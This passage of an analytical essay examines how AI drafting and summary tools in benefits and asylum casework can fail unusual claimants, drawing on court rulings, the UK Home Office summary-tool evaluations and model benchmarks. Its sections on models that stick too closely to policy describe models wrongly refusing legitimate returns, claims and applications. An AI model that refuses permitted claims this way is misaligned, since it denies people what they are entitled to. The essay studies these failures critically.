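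Later applicants tried to link Chinook to specific mistakes. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews these cases and concludes that a general objection to the software is not enough. In Raja (2023), the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss a key consideration. In Safarian (2023), the officer's notes consisted largely of stock phrases that appeared to come from Chinook. The judge said stock phrases were not automatically improper, but set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical.

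Khosravi (2023) is closer to Ms R's problem. The applicant had explained in some detail why her study plan made sense for a change of career. The officer's reasons did not address this explanation, and the court found that the officer had not adequately considered it. Justice Grammond did not find that Chinook had necessarily caused the error, but indicated that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application. A summary that omits a decisive fact gives the officer such a view.

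In Mehrara (2024), the officer doubted an applicant's study plan despite evidence linking it to her education, work and business plans. The court set aside the refusal because the officer had not explained why the doubts outweighed that evidence. It found no sufficient link between the mistake and the Chinook processing software, but warned that systematically deleting material generated by such software may not be best practice, especially where the software has flagged risks.

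Applicants in these cases did better when they compared the officer's reasons with their own evidence than when they attacked the software. This approach helps an unusual claimant whose decisive fact is plainly on file, because she doesn't need to know how the tool works, but it helps less if a claimant has to prove what the tool did. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, points out that applicants carry the burden of showing the software's effect but often cannot get the information they need to do so.

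### The phantom citation

The Federal Court's ruling of 3 November 2026 in Horvath v. Canada concerns an error that anyone can find by looking up a case. Dezso Horvath received refugee protection in Canada in 2016. The government later learned that Hungary had issued a warrant for him over the alleged harassment of a former partner, and asked the Refugee Protection Division, a tribunal, to cancel his status. He denied the offence and said his former employer, a Hungarian police force, had invented the charges in retaliation. The tribunal cancelled his status in December 2024.

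The case depended partly on whether harassment was a serious crime, since a person who has committed a serious non-political crime abroad cannot be a refugee. Without naming a case, the tribunal member quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held that criminal harassment is a serious non-political crime". Justice Grant found that the quotation did not appear in the court's rulings. *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR* (Fleury, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer admitted noticing the problem but called it a typographical error, an explanation the judge did not accept.

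Justice Grant said that he would have overlooked a missing reference to a real case and would not have worried much about an accurate paraphrase of settled law. But the tribunal had relied on an apparently nonexistent decision to answer the pivotal question. He did not know how the quotation had arisen or what part it had played in the member's thinking, and he held that the error undermined the tribunal's decision. He also faulted the member for ignoring Horvath's actual sentence, reportedly 180 hours of community work. Taking the errors together, he sent the case to a different decision-maker.

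Nobody has established that AI produced the quotation. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that the question never came up in the proceedings. Horvath's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, doubts that the member used an AI tool and suspects a careless misreading of the many cases the government had supplied. The Immigration and Refugee Board, the tribunal's parent body, says it directs members not to use AI when deciding cases or writing decisions. Members may not all follow that direction, but it would be wrong to cite Horvath as a finding about AI.

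The ruling still matters for drafting aids because the decision did not stand even though the member was responsible for it. The judge did not need to know who or what had invented the quotation. The member's reasons also made a sweeping statement about harassment while ignoring the sentence one man had received. An official who signed a model's draft with the same faults would have no better defence.

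### The opinion on the Home Office tools

In March 2026, the Open Rights Group published a legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools by the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. The group, which campaigns against uses of AI that threaten migrants' rights, said the opinion "opens the way to legal challenges by asylum applicants", as reported in EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*. Working from public information, the barristers argue that Britain could not meet its duty to assess rigorously whether someone would face torture or inhuman treatment abroad if software decided the claims. They do not say that asylum officials must avoid AI. Software that assists a human decision-maker need not breach that duty if there are proper safeguards.

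The barristers argue that common law fairness gives applicants the right to know about the tools and see the summary. The standard of fairness is higher when a wrong refusal can return someone to persecution. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the Home Office does not give asylum claimants details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this.

Applicants can also get access to the summary through data protection law. The summary is personal data, so under the UK's version of the GDPR the Home Office must keep it accurate, and applicants can ask to see it and have errors corrected or missing information added. There is an exemption where these rights would prejudice immigration control, but according to the Open Rights Group opinion, it is doubtful that this could apply to interview summaries. Applicants who don't know the summary exists are unlikely to ask for it.

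The barristers rely on the public sector equality duty, which requires authorities to consider how their actions affect groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex and disability. They argue that the Home Office must investigate, before and after adopting the tools, whether they work worse for some groups. The Home Office carried out an equality assessment for the pilots but declined to publish it, so the barristers could not be satisfied that it had met the duty.

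The opinion also assesses the tools against the UK AI Playbook, government guidance from February 2025 that sets ten principles for departments. One principle requires "meaningful human control at the right stage", and the guidance calls for humans to validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. Another principle is that departments should use the right tool for the job, which may not be AI. The barristers ask why the Home Office needs a tool that rewrites an interview when an index could direct the official to the paragraphs about torture. An official who followed the index would read the applicant's own words, although an index can also miss a paragraph.

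The barristers think it unlikely that the Home Office has a direct legal duty to follow the Playbook as a whole, but they expect courts to use the Playbook when judging whether a department acted reasonably and fairly. They think the Home Office would have to follow its own policy on AI in asylum decisions, if it issued one, unless it had a good reason not to.

The government's main answer is that people decide every claim. Norris told Parliament that AI "does not make decisions" on asylum applications, and in another answer he said that officials could not use the summary tool to decide a claim. He also said that the Home Office follows government guidance but that its pilots predated the Playbook. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing that recommends suspending both tools, Alsherif and Deen (2026) treat this as confirmation that the department did not follow the Playbook, but his words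 do not confirm this. They note, more convincingly, that both tools went into full use after the Playbook appeared, so the timing of the pilots does not explain what the department did later.

Alsherif and Deen also object that a human sign-off does not solve the problem, because the tools write the text that a caseworker reads before deciding. They say caseworkers have no duty to check that text against the source. The Home Office does require its decision-makers to read all the evidence, which would serve much the same purpose if they always did it, but the barristers suspect that officials do not. A summary saves time mainly by replacing some reading, so the barristers doubt that officials could study every interview in full and still gain much from the tool.

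### What a signature can prove

Officials signed other people's drafts long before language models existed. Ministers approve letters that civil servants write, and senior caseworkers adopt the recommendations of junior ones. If an adjudicator has read Ms R's interview, considered the danger and found that it does not meet the test, it makes little difference whether she or a model typed the explanation. Haghshenas is persuasive on this point. A rule that invalidated every decision prepared with software would penalise officials who use it carefully, and it would not prevent careless refusals that officials type themselves.

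The older law on briefings also covers facts that the signer never saw. In Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend (1986), a mining company had told the Australian government that an official report understated how much a proposed grant of Aboriginal land would harm the company's interests. The department's briefing to a new minister left this out, and he approved the grant. The High Court of Australia ruled against him. A minister may rely on a summary, but if it omits a material fact that he is bound to consider, he has failed to consider that fact. The English Court of Appeal endorsed this approach in 2005. There seems to be no good reason to treat a model's summary more generously than a civil servant's.

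In Ms R's case, the adjudicator's signature shows who took responsibility for the refusal, and perhaps that the adjudicator agreed with it, but not that she knew about the danger. If the adjudicator read the whole interview and missed the sentence about the danger, she made an ordinary human mistake, which Ms R can challenge by pointing to the page. If the adjudicator read only a summary that left the sentence out, Ms R can point to the same page and may also be able to argue that the human involvement was not meaningful. That argument requires evidence of what the adjudicator opened and read, which the agency holds.

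Ms R's position is worst if nobody asked why she left and the danger never entered the file. Even an adjudicator who wrote the refusal herself could then give reasons that match the record, and a court comparing the two would find nothing wrong. Ms R would have to argue that the agency made inadequate inquiries, or give the missing evidence on appeal.

An adjudicator may also read the draft refusal before she opens the interview record, and then read the interview with that outcome already in mind. She will have seen the decisive fact, but whether people in her position notice such facts is a question for experiments. The law already requires more than reading the page, because the reasons must respond to the evidence. An agency that wants to defend these decisions should keep the model's text, the official's changes and a record of which documents she opened and when. If it deletes the summary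 once the letter goes out, it may be unable to prove that anyone considered the danger Ms R mentioned, even though she can still prove that she mentioned it.

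## How a language model can drift toward the usual case

Ms R's sentence about danger can be lost before it reaches a language model, or it can reach the model but have too little effect on the draft. Either fault makes a wrong refusal more likely, because most people who resign do not qualify, and without the danger her case looks like theirs.

### How much the danger should count

Suppose 1,000 people resign and 100 of them qualify, for various reasons. Twenty of those 100 report a danger like Ms R's. Nine of the 900 who do not qualify also report one, perhaps because the danger was slight or because they really left for a better job. The detail therefore appears in 20 percent of qualifying claims and 1 percent of the others, which makes it 20 times as likely in a qualifying claim. Of the 29 people who report it, 20 (69 percent) qualify.

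Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine a general rate with particular evidence, gives the same answer. The base rate is the share of all resignations that qualify, here 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. The rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the person qualifies than if she does not. The likelihood ratio for Ms R's evidence is 20.

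| Weight given to the danger | Odds that she qualifies | Chance that she qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (full weight) | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4.5 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 1 (as if she had never mentioned it) | 1 to 9 | 10% |

A draft that gave the danger a factor of only 4.5 might still mention it, and the adjudicator might assume that the tool had accounted for it. On the logarithmic scale, where separate pieces of evidence add up, a factor of 4.5 has almost exactly half the weight of a factor of 20, and losing that much is enough to make refusal look more likely than payment.

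Payment becomes the likelier outcome only when the evidence multiplies the odds of qualifying by more than (1 − p)/p, where p is the base rate. At a base rate of 10 percent the threshold is 9, but if only 2 percent of resignations qualified it would be 49. The rarer it is to qualify, the less weight a claimant's evidence can lose before the likelier outcome changes from payment to refusal. Someone who resigned out of boredom, however, is correctly refused whether the model gives his evidence full weight or almost none.

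A language model does not work through Bayes' rule when it writes, so these figures are only a standard for judging how far a draft has moved from what the evidence supports.

### Why a good base rate does not settle her claim

If the 10 percent figure were exactly right, an agency that used it to decide every resignation case would refuse all 1,000 people. It would be right 900 times, and all 100 of its mistakes would be refusals of people who were entitled to the money.

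The rate also depends on the group. It is 10 percent for people who resign, 69 percent for people who resign and report a danger, and may differ again for people who resign from Ms R's factory. Even the 69 percent does not justify paying her, because nine of the 29 people who report a danger do not qualify and the percentage cannot show whether she is one of them. The legal test is whether the danger was real and whether she left because of it. The factory's accident book can help to answer that, unlike the number of other people who lose their claims. Suppose a safety inspector's report on her machine is 50 times as likely to exist if she qualifies as if she does not. Finding the report would then raise her odds of qualifying from 20:9 to 1,000:9, or more than 99 percent. The 69 percent is most useful as a reason to ask for the report.

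Officials need general knowledge to test a claimant's own evidence. An asylum official, for example, uses reports about a country to judge whether an account of persecution is plausible, and can reasonably look for some support for a very unlikely story. Relying on a success rate, such as a nationality's protection rate, replaces the claimant's evidence instead of testing it.

An agency's records may not give the true rate either. If officials had wrongly refused 30 of the 100 people who qualified, the files would show a rate of 7 percent. A tool that started from that rate and gave the danger its full weight would put Ms R's chance of qualifying at 60 percent instead of 69, so the earlier mistakes would count against her before anyone had read her interview.

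### Common text is easier to produce

During its initial training, a model adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of each token that came next in a large collection of text. A pattern that occurs thousands of times is therefore reinforced far more often than one that occurs twice. If most of the text about people who resign goes on to say that they do not qualify, the model tends to produce that continuation. The input can override this tendency. A plain statement that Ms R left because a machine was unsafe should make a refusal much less likely. The risk of a refusal is higher if she says that "the guard had been off the press since March", because the model then has to connect the missing guard to the legal idea of danger.

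Such defaults can be strong even on very simple requests. The essay *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that the model Qwen3 chose Wednesday about 80 percent of the time when asked for a random weekday. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested requests to choose evenly among several options, and more than 94 percent of calls gave the same option. On some requests, the most likely option led by odds of more than a million to one. Users can usually raise a setting called temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, but no permitted setting could close a gap that wide.

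Unlike a request for a random weekday, Ms R's claim has a right answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some combinations of model and data produce answers that are too varied rather than too similar. The idea that models drift toward the usual case by this route in casework is therefore an inference from simpler tasks.

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) scores models on questions about SNAP, the American food benefit formerly known as food stamps. Models did worse on average with recent changes to the law, such as those on immigrants' eligibility, but did better on new exceptions to the work requirements, which changed at the same time. Vals AI suspects that the latest models had more to learn from because people had written much more about the work requirements, but it did not test that explanation.

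### Preference training rewards familiar wording

Developers usually train a model further by having people compare or rate its answers, so that it learns to produce the kind the raters prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favour familiar text even when it is no more correct, a tendency they call typicality bias.

To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness score. They used models without preference training to measure how predictable each answer was, and compared that with the raters' helpfulness scores. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimated strength of the bias, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one measuring model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, where zero would mean no bias.

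The paper also derives what training on such ratings does. If the original model gives an answer y the probability p(y), the fully trained model gives it a probability proportional to

p(y)^γ × exp(r(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Here r(y) is the answer's true quality, and β controls how closely training holds the model to its original behaviour. When two answers are equally good, their relative likelihood depends only on the first part of the formula. If γ is 2, an answer that was nine times as likely as the other becomes 81 times as likely.

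The correct grant is better than the usual refusal, so the second part of the formula can still favour the grant in Ms R's case. Suppose the original model was k times as likely to produce the refusal as the grant. Rearranging the formula shows that the grant becomes the more likely output only if its advantage in quality is greater than (α + β) × ln k. Raters who can see that the refusal is wrong give the grant that advantage, but raters who see a fluent letter without the interview or the statute have no reason to do so. Zhang and colleagues measured ratings of general answers, many of which had no legal consequences, so any effect on the outcomes of claims is an inference from their work. Their evidence applies more directly to the reasons in a letter, where several wordings are equally correct and the model is likely to use the stock phrase.

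Zhang and colleagues also suggest, as a remedy, asking the model for several answers with a probability for each. In creative writing this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. A caseworker could ask in the same way which outcomes a file might support, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that use. They also used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

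Training for reward can also lead a tool to ask everyone the same questions. In an experiment in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a system had to find out how eight users liked to have a medical problem explained. One was a doctor who wanted clinical depth, and another was an artist who liked analogies. The system asked all eight about hands-on verification, then storytelling, then error prevention, because it had learned a fixed script that did not adapt to their replies. It was a comparison system, and the study was about personal preferences, not unemployment claims. Still, if a tool for suggesting questions had learned a script that suited most people who resign, it might never suggest asking Ms R about her machine.

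### Compression drops what looks marginal

A 300-word summary of a 15,000-word interview has to leave most of it out. The summaries that a model learned from tend to keep whatever is repeated, comes first or is covered at length in the source. Ms R may have spent ten minutes on her shifts and one sentence on the danger, so a model's summary could omit the danger.

A request to "summarise this interview" does not include the rules that make a fact decisive, so nothing in the model's input marks the missing machine guard as more than background. If an agency lists the qualifying reasons in its standing instructions, the model is more likely to include facts that match them. But if the only danger on that list is faulty machinery, the list could make things worse for the worker whose customer threatened to kill her.

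Losses also build up when each text is based on the one before. Suppose an interviewer's notes, a summary of the notes and a draft based on the summary each preserve a decisive fact 90 percent of the time. Only 73 percent of such facts reach the draft. For the other 27 percent, the danger has a weight of 1, Ms R's chance returns to 10 percent, and nothing in the draft suggests that a fact is missing.

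An agency can test for this kind of drift more directly than for the others, by marking the decisive facts in a set of real interviews and checking whether the summaries include them.

### Retrieval returns the policy for the common situation

A policy search can fail Ms R even when the danger is clearly stated. The software usually passes a fixed number of passages to the model, such as the five that best match the query. An agency is likely to have stated its general rule on resignation many times, in the manual, training notes, standard letters and answers to common questions, but it may have stated the exception for danger only once. If five passages on the general rule match the query slightly better than the exception does, the model doesn't receive the exception. The draft might then summarise those five passages accurately and say that the claimant reported unsafe machinery but that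 the guidance makes no allowance for working conditions.

The closest evidence concerns legal research tools. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested several of them on questions about American benefits law, including whether Alabama may recover overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefit. A tool called STARA cited the section that allows it. Westlaw AI's long answers cited several provisions only loosely related to the question, and Lexis+ AI's short answers were somewhat incomplete. Search tools clearly return near misses, but it is still an inference that, in casework, these tend to be the rules for common situations.

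A draft can be wrong because the retrieved passages were incomplete, so checking them before blaming the model's reasoning is worthwhile. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found this problem in a published test of tax questions. For one question, the statutory extract supplied with the test left out the table of tax rates needed for the answer, so a model could apply every rule it had received and still get the tax wrong.

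### Past decisions carry their pattern over

Agencies can show a model how to write decisions by putting old ones in its input, or by training it further on a larger collection. Suppose an agency picks ten past resignation decisions at random as examples. If 10 percent of all its past resignation decisions were grants, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten examples are refusals. If 2 percent involved a danger like Ms R's, there is an 82 percent chance that none of the ten did. The model's input would then contain many examples of refusing someone who resigned and probably none of assessing a danger. Some of the old decisions about people like her will also have been wrong, and the examples won't be marked to show this.

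The examples in a prompt can strongly affect the results. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on contracts and other legal texts, using standard prompts with five or six worked examples. On one task GPT-5.4 got 83 of 154 clauses right, while two Claude models got 148 and 149 with the same prompt. Simpson and colleagues link the low score to the prompt's format, which they say drew models toward answering "yes". They did not vary the mix of outcomes in the examples, so they did not isolate the effect of that mix, which matters most here.

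A worse form of this problem could arise if an agency trained its tool on decisions the tool had drafted. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated a similar process with simple statistical data. Each model learned from data that the previous model had generated, after a filter removed items that looked wrong by a local standard. When new data replaced old, the smallest group disappeared with samples of 100 or 300 and nearly disappeared with 500. When the old data stayed in the pool, the group still shrank. A supervisor who approves drafts because they look normal only loosely resembles that filter. Still, an agency could reduce the risk by keeping older human decisions, especially the rare grants, in the training set.

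### Models that stick too closely to a policy

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) reports that good examples can carry over as well as bad ones. The study put ten scenarios, each with a policy and six degrees of violation, to 303 American adults and 13 models. In one, a shop takes back shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that was torn when it arrived. About 73 percent of people would accept the return. The models mostly refused, and the reason OpenAI's o1 gave was that the shirt was not in its original condition. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and degree of violation, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

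In another scenario, a family's income is one dollar above the limit for a welfare benefit. About 79 percent of people would have paid the family at once. An official would normally have to refuse, because an income limit is a fixed rule, so a strict model would be right to disagree with most people. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that specialists might stay closer to policy than the lay people in their study, and that strictness can be desirable where an exception has serious legal consequences. Their study measures how far models differ from ordinary people, and only some of those differences would be errors in casework.

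Strictness might even help Ms R, because the exception for danger is part of the rule. A model that applies the rule to the letter should draft a decision to pay her, provided that its input includes both the exception and the danger. The claimants most at risk from strictness are those who need an official to depart from a policy, as Kanthasamy did in Canada, or to recognise that their situation meets a test even though no guidance mentions it.

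Asking the models to reason from an ethical theory made little difference, and asking one of them to reason step by step cut its average distance from the human refusal rate only from 45 to 41 percentage points. Further training worked better. Training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 50 written explanations from people for each scenario cut the gap from 43 points to 16, and the gap was 24 points on scenarios outside its training. Training it on yes-or-no answers alone cut the gap only to 29. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with the answers alone than with the explanations. All 13 models are now superseded, so the rates are a poor guide to a tool bought today. The training result is still useful to an agency that has kept well-reasoned decisions on unusual claims.

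### Exceptions within exceptions

Simpson and colleagues tested models on rules that contain their own exceptions, a situation closer to Ms R's. They gave each model the full rules and a list of facts about an applicant, such as her age and qualifications. The 99 scenarios covered two real requirements for British citizenship, knowledge of life in the UK and of English, and every leading model they tried got all of them right. The English-language requirement has several alternative routes and exemptions, so the models could handle some unusual applicants. A small, cheap model, GPT-5-nano, got only 21 of the 43 English-language scenarios right and wrongly refused the applicant in the other 22. An agency therefore needs to know which model its supplier is using.

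The leading models had more trouble with an invented law on spacecraft crews. The law requires 500 flight hours and a licence, exempts people aged 60 or over, withdraws that exemption for orbital missions, and exempts anyone with 1,000 hours whatever their age. Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 scenarios right in March 2026, while GPT-5.4 got all 68 right. Claude's seven errors were all wrongful refusals, including that of a 59-year-old with exactly 1,000 hours. The researchers ran each of those seven scenarios ten times and got no correct answers, so taking the majority answer from repeated runs would not have helped.

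They then tried a prompt that told Claude Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but wrongful grants rose from none to 20. One went to an applicant with 499 hours where the law required 500. An agency that tries to protect unusual claimants by adding a warning to its prompt should therefore count both kinds of mistake.

Most of the original errors had gone by April, when a model with the same name scored 67 out of 68, though Claude Sonnet 4.6's score had fallen from 62 to 60. Newer versions have since replaced these models too. The pull was sometimes toward acceptance: in a later set of insurance scenarios, three of four configurations wrongly accepted the same claim. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a rule engine as an alternative to this use of language models, so their emphasis calls for some caution, although their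 own figures show the models' improvement. Their scenarios also gave the model every relevant fact in a list, whereas Ms R's adjudicator first has to find the danger in an interview.

### The usual reading of a broad test

A model can have all the facts and still disadvantage an unusual claimant by reading a legal test narrowly. In Poland, local boards decide whether a disabled person needs constant or long-term help because her ability to live independently is severely limited. The regulations tie this to "basic life needs", and the board's decision affects what support a family receives.

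Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, gave fictional case descriptions of people with conditions such as autism and ADHD to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models. The models granted support about as often as the physicians, averaging 3.6 awards to the physicians' 3.7, while the psychologists averaged 5.4. Physicians and psychologists had rated the people's level of functioning similarly, so they seem to have interpreted the test differently. Most physicians and most models described basic needs as things like eating, washing and dressing, whereas most psychologists included communication and relationships. Someone who can dress and cook but cannot make herself understood would be more likely to get support under the psychologists' reading.

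The study has no correct answers to compare these decisions with, so it cannot show that the models were wrong. It does suggest that a drafting aid could lead members of a board to adopt one profession's reading, even though the board includes several professions for good reason.

The researchers also tested two ways presentation might mislead an assessor. They put a person's difficulties at the start of the description instead of spreading them through it, and they replaced a neutral or cheerful photograph with an unhappy one. Neither change significantly affected the models or the experts. That is mildly encouraging, but the samples were small and the changes may have been too subtle. The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since been replaced by a newer generation.

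### Current models on easy questions with a twist

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 136 easy questions and three close variants of each, with names, order or details changed. The researchers, who work at Google, put all 544 questions to each model six times. The best five models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent.

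Some of the errors look very much like drift toward the usual case. In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the question had changed. These were less than 1 percent of all attempts, on questions the researchers chose because some model had failed them. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters less for interviews and letters. If drift errors were as common in casework, an agency with 100,000 claims a year could have several hundred of them, but nobody knows whether they would be.

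For casework, the results on individual variants matter more than the average. When one of the better models failed on a set of four variants, it usually failed on only one. If two claimants described the same danger in different words, a tool might recognize the danger in one description and miss it in the other. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant, so a second model may be a poor check on the first. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

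People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Models therefore seem well suited to checking whether a listed exception applies once the facts are known, a task on which a tired official may do worse. People can also give the familiar answer to an unfamiliar question. When the researchers asked about a treaty-related event that had never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

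### Benefits questions and faulty answer keys

Real benefits questions are harder, partly because the person asking rarely supplies all the facts. Vals AI and its policy experts wrote 459 SNAP scenarios with a marking scheme for each. As of 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 76.9 percent, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.6 percent. Models had particular difficulty when several rules interacted, such as those on household membership, deductions and state limits, and when the answer depended on a local office's own procedure. A claimant with a rare combination of ordinary facts is likely to need that kind of answer. The test covers advice to the public, so the scores do not measure the accuracy of decisions.

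In June, Vals AI had tested an earlier group of models under three conditions. They averaged 28.2 percent when they had to answer at once, 32.7 percent with a web search and 52.7 percent when they could ask follow-up questions. A tool that prompts the right question may help someone like Ms R more than one with access to more sources.

All such scores depend on the answer key, and keys can also be wrong about unusual cases. Xiao and Cai audited nine public tests of whether models apply written rules. In a set of 300 tax problems, the program that produced the official answers omitted an instruction to enter zero when a result was negative. Correcting it changed 27 answers, including one taxpayer's from a $387 refund to a $703 bill. In another test, the marking software deleted decimal points, so it treated $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million and rejected a correct answer.

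Their most telling example concerns a worker called Lucy who has a grievance meeting with her employer. One question asks who can accompany her "other than a colleague and her trade union representative". The official answer still includes both, and is almost the same as the test's answer to the ordinary version of the question. A model that gave the usual answer would therefore match the key more closely than one that noticed the exclusion.

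## Checking summaries of interviews and case notes

A summary is easier to check than most of what a model writes, because the interview is on file and anyone with access can compare the two. Home Office specialists have done this for Asylum Case Summarisation, a tool that condenses asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. They reviewed its summaries during a pilot in 2024 and a sample after the full rollout in April 2026.

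### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office piloted the tool in two decision-making units, which it picked because they were available. For eight weeks from May 2024, 60 officials used the summaries and 15 worked without them. For another eight weeks from September, 45 used them and 15 did not. The officials logged their own cases, 334 in the group with the tool and 95 in the group without it.

Officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 percent, which implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. They said the summary refreshed their memory and told them what the claim was about. But it gave no page references, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple, and some officials said they saved little time as a result. Johari (2026) objects that the tool rebuilds the applicant's account without showing where the new version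 departs from the original. An official who doubts a line in the summary has to search a transcript of perhaps 50 pages to check it.

Technical specialists reviewed each summary for accuracy before any official saw it. They removed the 9 percent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases as usual.

Only 26 people answered the survey after the first phase, and the Home Office discarded the second survey because it drew only six replies. Of the 26, 77 percent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it gave the right amount of information. Critics often repeat the evaluation's finding that 23 percent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If that figure comes from the same survey, it represents six people. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a news report that half of the officials who tried the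 tool complained of incorrect information, but the published evaluation does not include that figure.

### What the pilot could not detect

The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor worsened decisions. Reviewers scored a sample of decisions from each group, and similar proportions passed. For the most common nationality, the two groups' outcomes did not differ significantly.

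But no official in the pilot worked from a summary that the specialists had rejected. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials decide 10 percent of claims wrongly when they have a good summary or none, and 30 percent wrongly when they have a faulty one. If specialists first remove the 9 percent of summaries that are faulty, officials make mistakes in 10 percent of claims with or without the tool, and it looks harmless. If nobody removes them, the error rate with the tool is 11.8 percent, or 18 more wrong decisions in every 1,000. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with a specialist's review of every summary. The 23 minutes do not include the time those reviews took.

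The removals may also have exaggerated the time saving. Long or confusing interviews probably produce more faulty summaries. If the test group's results left out those cases, its remaining cases were easier than those of the comparison group, which kept all its cases.

The Home Office compared outcomes only for the most common nationality, because the numbers were too small to test every characteristic. This left out most kinds of unusual claimant, such as applicants from countries that few people flee. Unusual claimants of the most common nationality were included, but errors in their cases could easily go unnoticed in the total. Suppose each group had 100 applicants of that nationality, of whom 60 should succeed, three of them because of a rare decisive fact. If the officials with summaries wrongly refused those three and decided everyone else correctly, they would grant 57 claims instead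 of 60, a difference that could easily arise by chance. If they also wrongly granted three other claims, the total would still be 60.

The quality scores are also weak evidence. They come from Calibre, the system in which the Home Office records its checks on decisions. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports on how well those checks work. In the year to March 2025, which includes the whole pilot, reviewers rated 51 percent of sampled decisions satisfactory, 42 percent unsatisfactory but correct in outcome, and 7 percent both unsatisfactory and wrong.

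Tuckett also found reason to doubt the reviewers. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the technical specialists' assessments every two months, but some units did not. In the year to October 2025, only 38 percent of these second checks on decisions were satisfactory, up from the year before. When reviewers are this unreliable, two groups can get similar scores even if one makes more mistakes.

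The Home Office acknowledged several of these limits. It said that the units were not representative and that officials' own logs might be inaccurate, and it recommended continuous monitoring and a full evaluation after deployment. Outsiders cannot easily examine the pilot further. When someone asked for more information about the evaluation, the Information Commissioner, who rules on such disputes, held in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department was entitled to withhold it.

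### Checks after the rollout

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), which draws on a freedom of information response, reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live use between April and July 2026. They passed 139 and failed 45, which leaves 19 unaccounted for.

The second review may partly explain the 19 summaries without a recorded result. Summaries get a second review if they fail or a specialist flags them. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time, 11 more than had failed, so at least 11 must have been included because a specialist flagged them. Some or all of these may be among the 19, but that is only an inference, and it would still leave at least eight without a recorded result. Of the 56, 30 failed again.

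| How to count | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First review, treating the 19 as passes | 45 of 203 | 22% |
| First review, leaving the 19 out | 45 of 184 | 24% |
| First review, treating the 19 as failures | 64 of 203 | 32% |
| Second review, as a share of the whole sample | 30 of 203 | 15% |

The second review also suggests that the specialists disagreed with each other. If all 45 failures were among the 56, second reviewers reversed at least 15 of them. Such reversals mostly favour the tool, because second reviewers can correct a mistaken failure but never see a bad summary that was passed without a flag. An agency that copied this process should send some of the passes to a second reviewer too.

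The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the Open Rights Group contrasts the 22 and 15 percent with the pilot's 9 percent. The live results are not reassuring, but the three figures do not measure the same thing. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. After the rollout, they could also fail a summary for not being useful, which would tend to raise the rate, but missing information alone no longer counted as a failure, which would tend to lower it. A fair comparison would require specialists to mark both sets of summaries by the same rules.

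The group also estimates that the specialists checked about 0.3 percent of the cases processed in those months, by dividing the 203 summaries by roughly 70,000 cases. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. A random sample of 203 can give a rough failure rate for a very large number of summaries, so the low percentage matters less than it may seem. But such a sample would contain very few unusual claimants, and if the specialists did not choose the 203 at random, the failure rate may not apply to the other summaries.

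In the 2024 pilot, specialists intercepted each bad summary they found. If a specialist reviews only a few summaries in every thousand, nearly all the bad ones reach the official who decides the case.

### How an omission can pass

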